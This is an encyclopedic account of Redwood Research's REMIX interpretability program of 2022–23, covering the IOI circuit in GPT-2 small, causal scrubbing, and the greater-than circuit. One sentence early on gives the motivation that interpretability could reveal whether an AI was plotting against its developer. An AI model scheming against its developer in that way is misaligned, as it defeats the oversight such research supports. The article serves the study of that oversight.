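# REMIX: Redwood Research's mechanistic interpretability program of winter 2022–23

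## Redwood Research before REMIX and the circuit it took as a model, 2021 to October 2022

The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) was a month-long program that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022–23. It paid a large group of people, most of them new to mechanistic interpretability, to work out how small language models produce particular behaviors. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations of a neural network's internal parts explain what the network does.

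### A young lab changes direction

Much of what is public about Redwood Research's early decisions comes from the later recollections of two of its researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, they date the lab's start to mid-2021, when Shlegeris and several others dropped an earlier project to do experimental work on AI safety. By that October, Redwood had ten staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a group working on the theory of AI alignment, sat on Redwood's board.

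Redwood's first project was adversarial training. People searched for inputs that fooled a classifier, and Redwood retrained the classifier on those inputs. Redwood hoped that a model continuing snippets of fan fiction would never describe an injury. The classifier became somewhat more robust but was still far from perfect, and Redwood later apologized for a first write-up that overstated the results.

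Redwood judged the project a success before those results were in, which Shlegeris later considered premature. In late 2021, Redwood split its research in two. One half continued adversarial training and the other began working on interpretability.

Shlegeris gives several reasons for the second half. Chris Olah's team at the AI company Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the inner structure of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and the direction looked promising. Christiano thought the idea was reasonable and suggested some places to start. Shlegeris also considered himself good at inventing mathematical concepts and thinking up experiments, and interpretability seemed to reward those skills, though he has since come to regret this reasoning. The larger hope was that good enough interpretability would let a developer check whether an AI was plotting against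 it, and decline to deploy the AI if so.

These are memories from about four years on, and on at least one point they don't match the documents.

### The two bootcamps

Redwood started the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) at about the same time. MLAB taught machine learning engineering to people who wanted to work on AI safety. Shlegeris had learned web development at a coding bootcamp at 19 and wanted to recreate the experience. He attributes about 70% of the motivation for MLAB to helping people who were already interested in safety get jobs in it and do them better.

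The first MLAB ran for three weeks in January 2022, with an optional fourth week for projects. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* gives a planned size of about 20 people. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), where Shlegeris posted under his first name, counts 28 participants in the first bootcamp. Shlegeris recalls "40 participants or something" in the podcast, but the earlier figure is more reliable because it was published only four months after the event. He may have confused the two bootcamps, since the second was planned for 40 people.

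Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They built things from scratch, including GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, and tried some interpretability techniques on it. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants. Greenblatt also came to Redwood through MLAB, by writing curriculum and teaching, and later moved to the interpretability work.

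The second bootcamp was due to run from August 15 to September 2, 2022. Buck and Nadeau expected it to have more systematic material on interpreting transformers, because Redwood had spent the months since the first bootcamp working on that. They report that participants rated the first bootcamp highly. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, report that participants in the second gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend future MLAB programs to a friend or colleague. So by the autumn of 2022 Redwood knew how to teach groups of newcomers and had a piece of research that it wanted many more people to imitate.

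### What goes on inside a transformer

That research concerned one small habit of GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. Take this unfinished sentence:

*When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to*

A reader would continue with "John", and GPT-2 small nearly always gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". Redwood named the behavior indirect object identification, or IOI, because John is the indirect object of the verb and Mary is its subject.

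The model handles text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one breaks into several ("Tchaikovsky" becomes T, cha, ik and ovsky). The sentence above has fourteen, counting the comma. From these, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the fifteenth. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

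Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps a long list of numbers for each of the fourteen positions. This is the residual stream. At the start, each list encodes only which token stands at that position and where in the text the position is. The lists then pass through twelve layers, and each layer adds to them:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

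After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the stream at the final position, which here belongs to the word "to". The token "to" itself contains no information about John, so the model has to move the name there from the second position.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each layer. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of the head's attention that goes to that key's position. The head then takes information, called values, from the positions it attends to, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. Understanding a head therefore requires finding out which positions it attends to and what it writes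 to the stream.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in each layer processes each position separately. It can transform information already in the residual stream at that position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behavior. The basic tool for finding which components matter is patching. Researchers run the model on the sentence about John and Mary, then on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a flower to". They then repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its output from the second. If the model's preference for "John" shrinks, that head's original output contained something needed for the task.

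A knockout, the blunter version, replaces a component's output with its average over many sentences that contain three different names. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual level. Averaging over IOI sentences wouldn't work either, because they all repeat a name. The average would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is half the solution.

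### How GPT-2 small arrives at "John"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these tools to trace the whole behavior. Shlegeris, one of the five authors, remembers his part as mainly the advice to "find the biggest circuit ever".

They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one ("John" minus "Mary" in the example). They built test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

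Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with path patching, which patches only chosen routes between components, and found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Record that the token before was "Mary" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "Mary" | Attend to the first "Mary" |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "Mary" | Attend to "went", the token after the first "Mary" |
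| S-inhibition heads | 4 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | "to" | Attend to "John" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | "to" | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

Twenty-six heads are 18% of the model's total. The paper gives a smaller figure, 1.1%, because it counts each head separately at every position in the sentence.

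The circuit solves the task in much the same way a person could, by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and answering with the one left.

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. Previous-token heads have already stored at "went" that the preceding word was "Mary", and an induction head at the second "Mary" finds "went" by matching on that record. Anthropic researchers had earlier described induction heads as the parts that continue repeated sequences, favoring "went" after "Mary went … Mary". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "Mary", though Wang and colleagues did not establish in detail how that works.

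Next, the circuit suppresses the repeated name. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) put about half their attention on the second "Mary", and their output changes the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "John" toward the first "Mary".

What the S-inhibition heads pass on could be the name itself ("avoid Mary") or its place ("avoid the fourth token"). To separate the two, the researchers patched in these heads' output from altered sentences. Suppose the altered sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a flower to". The name to avoid is the same, but its first occurrence is now where "John" stands in the original. With that output patched in, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now leaned toward the wrong name. Across six combinations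 of this kind, a simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 when the information about place is correct and −1 when it is reversed. "Name" works the same way, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much as name, so the heads mostly pass along a pointer to where the information is. Redwood hoped REMIX would produce more findings like this.

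In the last step, with "Mary" suppressed, the name movers put on average 0.59 of their attention on the right name and copy it, which raises its logit. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers simulated full attention to a single name and looked at what each head would output. For all three, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers lower the right name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits the penalty in training when it guesses wrong.

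### The backup heads, and how complete the account is

Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, a much smaller drop than one would expect if they produced the answer.

Other heads had changed what they did. The negative name movers lowered the right name's score less than before, and one of them began to raise it. Heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like the originals, two copy both names equally, and the other two follow the subject in different ways. The researchers guessed, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

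Knocking out a part and checking for damage is the natural way to learn whether it matters, but by this test the three most important heads looked nearly dispensable. That is a problem for the whole method.

A circuit could also score well and still leave out much of what the model uses. With every other head knocked out, the full circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A cruder version without the backup and negative heads came closer to the whole model, missing by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, completeness, which requires that removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model reduce performance equally in both. If the model's performance falls less, the model has redundant components that the circuit lacks.

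The 26-head circuit passed on randomly chosen sets of heads and on whole groups of heads, while the crude circuit failed on both. The researchers then searched for the most damaging sets by adding heads one at a time, and both circuits failed badly. The gap for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

The explanation yielded a correct prediction. If the circuit works by finding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John had a good day. Mary gave a flower to". On such sentences the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The paper acknowledges that someone could have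 found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

A larger gap is that the researchers did not explain what the MLPs contribute. Knocking out any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those after the first layer destroyed the behavior. The result is a good map of which heads move the names around, but what happens between those heads remained unknown. Redwood was meanwhile developing causal scrubbing, a stricter test of such explanations.

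### A request for more behaviors

One circuit in one model says little about how language models work in general. In October 2022, with the IOI paper still forthcoming, Redwood Research announced that it was considering scaling up this line of research and asked the public for more behaviors to explain. It set three criteria:

1. The behavior occurs in the kind of text the model was trained on. Ideally a search pattern could pull out every instance.
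2. A simple rule describes it, preferably one that a short computer program could apply. The rule need not hold in every case.
3. GPT-2 small follows the rule. It need not always be right, or rank the expected answer first, so long as it gives that answer a high enough probability.

The third was restrictive, since the request describes GPT-2 small as "frankly not that good at most things". IOI did not fully meet the first, because no search pattern matches exactly the sentences that involve it.

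Redwood Research named acronym generation and induction, which means continuing repeated sequences, as the tasks that best met all three criteria. In acronym generation, the model continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". The rule is to join the first letters of the capitalized words and close the parenthesis, and a search pattern can find such passages. Other candidates included guessing someone's email address from their name and employer, raising a citation number from [1] to [2], and choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The team was less interested in closing parentheses on their own or in close variations on behaviors it already had.

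## How REMIX was designed and how it tested explanations, October 2022 to January 2023

Redwood planned to bring in newcomers to explain the behaviors it was collecting. On October 27, 2022, Max Nadeau, Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and a poster named Xander123 published the call for applications to REMIX.

### Terms and aims

Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 people, but the number who took part is not public. Participants would come to Berkeley for at least a month in December or January, and Redwood preferred people who could stay longer. It expected most to come as one large group in January, after a few early arrivals had tried out the materials. Redwood offered to cover housing and travel and to pay participants for their time. It did not state a rate, but promised to explain the payment structure before asking anyone to commit.

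Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests run by TripleByte and then had an interview. Redwood extended the application deadline from November 8 to November 13. Applicants needed basic Python, linear algebra and some practice with numerical software such as PyTorch, but no background in interpretability. Redwood especially wanted people who had done experiments in another science, including economics. Anyone who didn't know how a transformer works had to build one beforehand. Redwood also looked for team leaders, who would arrive early to learn the tools, stay for about two months and advise the others.

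The program's main aim was research. Redwood knew a fair amount about how GPT-2 small handles IOI, but not whether other models do it the same way or whether other behaviors work similarly. Studying more cases would help answer both questions, and each case might reveal something unexpected. It would also show how good the existing techniques were. Redwood also hoped to train people it might hire. It wanted practice running large joint projects because it thought a huge collaborative project on AI alignment might one day be useful.

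### The training week and the work after it

The first week resembled Redwood's earlier bootcamps, with a prepared curriculum and programming in pairs. Redwood published this approximate schedule:

| Day | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use Redwood's software to read the outputs of individual attention heads and intervene on them |
| Tuesday | Reproduce findings about induction heads in a small language model |
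| Wednesday | Test explanations of the same heads with causal scrubbing |
| Thursday | Reproduce causal scrubbing results on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses |
| Friday | Reproduce some of the IOI results |

For the remaining weeks, participants would work in small groups, by default on research that Redwood staff directed. Each group would explore how a model, probably GPT-2 small, performs some behavior, then form, test and refine a hypothesis. Participants would also present their findings and criticize those of other groups. Redwood considered setting up a wiki where people could cross-reference what they noticed about each part of the model.

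Experiments on a neural network are unusually easy to control. A researcher can rerun the model after changing only one feature of the input, and can record almost any internal value. Finding the right experiment is harder. One Redwood researcher described a repeating cycle of noticing something odd, forming a vague idea, testing it and turning out to be "kind of right but also kind of wrong". A partly correct hunch could also fail a careless test.

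Interpretability research had no clear standard of evidence, so a reviewer had to understand both the behavior and the proposed explanation in depth and then make a judgment. Redwood expected that dozens of newcomers working this way would produce unreliable results. It thought causal scrubbing had removed much of the problem, because the method automatically derives a large set of tests from an explanation. Participants could explore with any technique they liked, but they had to run causal scrubbing on all serious work before submitting it for internal review. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of the field, found that most studies still evaluated their explanations ad hoc.

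### How causal scrubbing works

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described causal scrubbing and invited readers to apply to REMIX in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives a fuller account. Any explanation of a model implies that some of its internal values could change without affecting the behavior being explained. Causal scrubbing changes all of those values at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

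Researchers begin by drawing the model as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries a result from one node to the next. They draw the explanation as a second, simpler graph and match each of its nodes to a different node of the model. If an arrow joins two nodes in the explanation, an arrow must also join their counterparts in the model. Model nodes without a counterpart are unimportant according to the explanation.

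One of Redwood's examples is a small network that receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second and node D combines the two checks. A further node, C, and the third number play no part. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick a random input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
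2. Start near the output, at D. Any other input with the answer "true" should serve D equally well, so pick one at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Move back to the nodes that feed D. On (8, 0, 4), the first check succeeds and the second fails. Compute A on a random input whose first number is greater than 3, and B on a random input whose second number is 3 or less.
4. Compute C on any input at all. Even inside A, take the second and third numbers from an unrelated input, since only the first should matter there.
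5. Run the rest of the network on these values and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat with many random choices and average the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "true", even though its parts have processed several different inputs. Redwood took the replacement values from real inputs rather than averages because later components may depend on the normal variation in a component's output. The hypothesis is only that this variation carries no information relevant to the task.

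The score uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, so lower is better:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The baseline is the loss when the part under study contributes nothing useful. Suppose the baseline loss is 4.0, the scrubbed loss is 3.4 and the intact model's loss is 3.0. The share recovered is then 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%. This share can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not literally the fraction of the model explained.

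### Induction heads

Redwood tried the method on the induction heads of a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the researchers chose tokens after which induction tends to help and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token, which was 0.160. When they ran two induction heads on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

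In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come from a previous-token head. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then refined the account:

| Explanation of what the induction heads use | Share recovered |
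|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves intact the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
| Returns to the 76% version, but for queries treats those three heads as attending only to the current token | 86% |
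| Adds special cases for the previous-token head, for instance after quotation marks | 89% |

The version with the highest score, 91%, was not the best explanation because it left four heads untouched and so did not explain what they do. The researchers accepted a score five points lower for a more specific explanation, then recovered three of those points with the special cases.

The standard account's poor score did not surprise some of the researchers who had first described induction heads. When Redwood asked them to guess it, their answers were roughly right. Many people had accepted this simple account, but it left out most of what mattered in a model with only 16 heads.

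### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's other test case was a transformer, with three layers and two attention heads per layer, that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open, so "(())" is balanced but "())(" is not. The model was right 99.99% of the time on random strings.

The researchers proposed that three heads supply the answer, with two comparing the counts and the third checking the nesting. This hypothesis recovered 88%. They raised that to 93% by adding that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

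They then made more detailed claims about where the heads get their information. Redwood Research reports 88% with the detailed claims about the counting heads, 84% with those about the nesting head and 72% with both. The last version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so small mistakes had many chances to lower the result.

A score of 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored its input could score about 87%. Redwood set the baseline by shuffling the right answers, which gave a loss of 4.30 because the model was then confidently wrong about many strings. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, compared with about 1.2 for the scrubbed model.

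Redwood conceded that it should have reported the comparison. It said that the scrubbed model's predictions were very confident, and that rescaling its outputs would probably make it much better than a constant guess. That is plausible, but it means readers need the baseline to interpret the percentage.

### Why a good score does not confirm an explanation

If an explanation is correct, the swaps should leave average performance unchanged, so a large drop is evidence against it. Unchanged performance doesn't prove the explanation correct, because a wrong explanation can also imply something true.

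Redwood pointed out several ways this can happen. If two features nearly always occur together, a researcher can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other with almost no loss in score. A model may also have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply, as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit may do. On examples where the rule does apply, those components only hurt performance, so scrubbing them away improves the score and makes the rule seem to explain more than it does. As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way hurt the score most.

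In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they already knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers tried all 24 orders as hypotheses, and orders with more wrong steps scored worse, as they should in a good test.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also gives examples in which a false hypothesis passes. Suppose the right answer is the sum of a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, and the model always answers 2 too high. A false hypothesis leaves out the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random with 1 or −1. The error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The paper recommends checking the loss on individual inputs,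 which reveals the cancellation, and Redwood's researchers said they had started to do so.

In a reply, Redwood accepted that false hypotheses can pass and described causal scrubbing as computing one especially demanding prediction of a hypothesis. It rejected the opposite complaint, that the test is too strict for a circuit, arguing that anyone who says a model has a certain structure is committed to the prediction, so a failed test needs an explanation. This is a good answer for precise claims. It helps less with a loose claim that a circuit does "most of the work", because the method allows only swaps that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent. Redwood itself called it inconsistent to be so strict about swaps and then accept imperfect scores.

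In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three ways to test explanations and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Causal scrubbing always accepts the empty hypothesis that every part of the model carries the entire input forward, because that hypothesis permits no swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later placed causal scrubbing within a general mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a complicated one.

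A network's behavior may not have a single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated explanations of Boolean functions and small networks and found that more than one can fit, according to *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability*, an undated paper on its author's own website. The ScrubID software is meant to detect this problem in transformer circuits. It supports causal scrubbing, but the paper's numerical results use only ordinary patching, so they are weak evidence about causal scrubbing itself.

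A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he couldn't tell whether the lower scores meant that an explanation was mostly right or useless. He wanted to judge explanations by whether they helped with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

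He later still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one. He believed few people used it because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. Another researcher replied that people had used it with decent success on very small models. The test could be slow, since in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

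### The software

Participants ran their experiments with rust-circuit, Redwood's library for rewriting computational graphs. The library let them split a model into parts, give each part a different input and see the results. Redwood considered such experiments error-prone and painful with other tools.

The central operation was to rewrite a model without changing its output. Suppose a researcher thinks that a simple function f captures everything relevant in an MLP. The researcher can write:

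MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

The two sides are equal for every input, so the model behaves as before. But the remainder in parentheses is now a separate node, and the researcher can replace it with its value on another input. If the model still performs well, f was a good enough description for the task. Redwood used the same technique on the three induction-model heads that attend to copies of the current token.

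Redwood later released the code and the REMIX training materials. Scheurer and colleagues used Redwood's implementation, the REMIX materials and some of Redwood's computing resources for their study. A Redwood researcher, however, advised outsiders to write their own version of causal scrubbing unless they had a particular reason to use Redwood's software. One reader wrote a limited version over a weekend, and another used their own version to check an explanation of how a small model does modular arithmetic.

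### The streetlight objection

The call also included a case against the research. Shlegeris's main concern was that Redwood had picked behaviors to study because it expected them to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where the light is good.

He suspected that IOI and acronym generation were exceptions, because a simple algorithm describes each of them. A model probably gets most of its ability from a huge number of correlations and rules of thumb, as Redwood's early look at how a model chooses between "is" and "was" had suggested. He thought it was unclear how to apply existing techniques to that kind of behavior, or even what would count as a successful explanation. REMIX's selection criteria called for behaviors that a short program could reproduce, which made the objection hard to avoid. Even many successful explanations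 of such behaviors would provide little evidence about the rest of the model.

Shlegeris nevertheless thought the work looked "pretty good". It addressed a part of the problem that he strongly suspected people could solve, while Redwood pursued other approaches to the harder part. Trying to explain behaviors had already led to causal scrubbing, and he still found new examples useful, though he thought they might become less useful after ten more.

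He estimated that the research would be worth the money spent on the program, and probably the organizers' time as well. But he considered it odd to expect progress from a large group of people working together. He wrote that Redwood was also running REMIX, to some extent, for the "more boring" benefits of training people and getting experience with large projects.

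## What the participants found, 2023

The fullest published result of REMIX explains how GPT-2 small chooses a number larger than one that appeared earlier in the text. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Ollie Liu of the University of Southern California did the work in the program. Alexandre Variengien, a Redwood intern and co-author of the IOI paper, supervised them. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) credit REMIX with many of the study's ideas, techniques and collaborations.

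The IOI paper had mapped the attention heads but did not explain what the MLPs contributed. In the greater-than study, the MLPs perform the central part of the computation.

### The task

Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as this:

*The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*

Any two-digit number above 32 makes sense next. The researchers built their sentences from 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "siege" and "pilgrimage", and start years between 1102 and 1798. They left out some years because of how the model splits text into tokens. For example, "1700" is a single token, so in ordinary text it is never split into "17" and "00".

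Their main measure was the probability difference. For a sentence with the start year 1732, it is:

probability difference = P(33 to 99) − P(00 to 32)

P is the total probability of the two-digit continuations in that range. The measure runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. Its top answer was right every time. The probabilities dropped off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model had learned from its training text how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

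A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the researchers checked whether the model's probabilities jumped at the start year. They subtracted the probability of the year just before it from that of the year just after. The average jump was 6.0 percentage points, which a constant answer would not produce.

### From the output back to the start year

To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching. It works like ordinary patching, except that it changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one term in one sum. A single test runs as follows:

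1. Run the model on the sentence with 1732.
2. Run it on the same sentence with 1701.
3. Pick a route, such as the one from MLP 10 straight to the logits, and replace what MLP 10 sends along it with the value from the 1701 sentence.
4. Leave everything else as it was, including what MLP 10 sends to the next layer.
5. Measure how far the probability difference falls.

The 1701 sentence differs from the original only in the last two digits of the start year. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will now do so for years after 01, many of which are wrong, so the damage is easy to see.

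Hanna and colleagues started at GPT-2 small's output and patched the direct route to it from each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The largest effects came from the MLPs in the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and from one head in layer 9.

Only attention heads could have moved the "32" to the end of the sentence, so the researchers patched the routes into each MLP in turn. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and the head in layer 9. MLP 8 depended on six more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

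All seven heads attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts each head's output directly into logits, and found that the heads raised the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary. The heads therefore copy "32" to the final position, much as the name movers in the IOI circuit copy "John", and the MLPs turn it into a preference for 33 and above.

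MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits for years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises them for roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, and patching its routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. MLP 10 works mainly through its direct route, where patching lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its route through the later MLP.

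### How much of the behavior the circuit accounts for

To test whether these parts were sufficient, the researchers ran most of the model on the 1701 sentences and used the original sentences only along the circuit's routes. The probability difference was 72.7%. The paper gives this as 89.5% of the original, though the rounded figures give 89.0%. The jump at the start year was 8%, slightly larger than the whole model's 6%.

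The opposite experiment tested whether the circuit was necessary. When the circuit received the 1701 sentences and the rest of the model received the originals, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put most of its probability on years that were too early.

These tests did not examine how the heads' own inputs were computed. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit back to the tokens, through the first four MLPs and three heads in layer 0. The extended circuit scored almost as high, at 71.5%, but the researchers did not explain the heads' queries and gave them the correct input.

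They also looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Most of them made almost no difference when patched. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern of scores to the possible end years, and the start year determines only how strongly it does so:

score added to year y = a₁(start) × w₁(y) + a₂(start) × w₂(y) + …

A single neuron can therefore turn its pattern w up or down, but moving a cutoff from 32 to 57 takes a sum of several neurons. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

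How the MLPs come to have the right activations remained unclear. When the researchers compressed the MLPs' inputs to two dimensions, the sentences lined up in order of their start years. This looked like a number line that the MLPs could use, and the tokens' initial representations already contained most of it. But the model seems able to do most of the task without this ordering. Removing those two dimensions changed performance little. A stronger intervention, which erased everything about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

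### Where the circuit carries over and where it misfires

A circuit that worked for only one sentence template would be of limited interest, so the researchers tested it on others. In the table, YY stands for the two digits that vary. The last column gives the share of the model's performance that remained when only the original circuit received the correct input.

| Prompt | GPT-2 small's continuation | Share recovered |
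|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger, correctly | 98.8% |
| A price range from 17YY dollars to 17… dollars | Larger, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger, wrongly | Over 90% |

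For the list of years, the model also used MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding them raised the share recovered from 67.8% to 90.3%.

The last two prompts call for a smaller number, but the model still uses the greater-than circuit, and disrupting the circuit on these prompts improved the answers. The circuit is also active on short lists of random years, which the model tends to continue with a later year for no good reason. The circuit could solve "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 small instead repeats YY, relying on a different set of components.

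Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. The MLPs could be a lookup table listing the years that come after each start year. Even then, the model has to apply the table in the right contexts, and it does so for wars, prices and lists. Its failures on "smaller than" and BC dates are evidence against a broader understanding of numbers. The study doesn't settle whether the model uses a lookup table or actually compares the years, since both would produce the same results in most of its tests.

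### What path patching leaves untested

The greater-than paper uses Redwood's rust-circuit library, but neither its text nor its nine appendices mention causal scrubbing, which REMIX required for serious work. There is no public information on whether Hanna and Liu ran causal scrubbing during the program.

The omission matters because path patching tests less than causal scrubbing does. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues describe it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. A path patching hypothesis specifies which routes matter but not what information they carry, so a good score supports the routes in the greater-than circuit more than the description of what each part does. The claim that the heads pass on the start year and the MLPs compare it with the candidates is based largely on the logit lens.

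The choice of 1701 is another weakness. An appendix shows that the heads attend rather little to the start year when it ends in 01. A patch from such a sentence therefore weakens the signal as well as changing the year, and patching only the heads' queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published their paper in April 2023 and turned path patching into a general test. They give every route from input to output its own copy of the input. They then feed the original text to the routes that a hypothesis calls important and a different text to all the others. The score is:

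share explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant routes patched / average change with every route patched)

The change is an absolute value for each input, which avoids the cancellation that *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* had demonstrated.

They applied the method to induction heads in a small model like the one Redwood had used to try out causal scrubbing. The standard account explained 28.2%, and a series of refinements raised this to 73.5%. Part of the gap arose because one of the two induction heads also favored some words simply because they had already appeared, regardless of what came before them.

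In their other experiment, they gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. Two of the 144 heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 8, explained 72.8% of the effect of the first number with all the MLPs left intact, and eight heads explained 98.0%. The top two heads are among the seven in Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit, which is good evidence that those two heads carry numbers in more than one kind of sentence.

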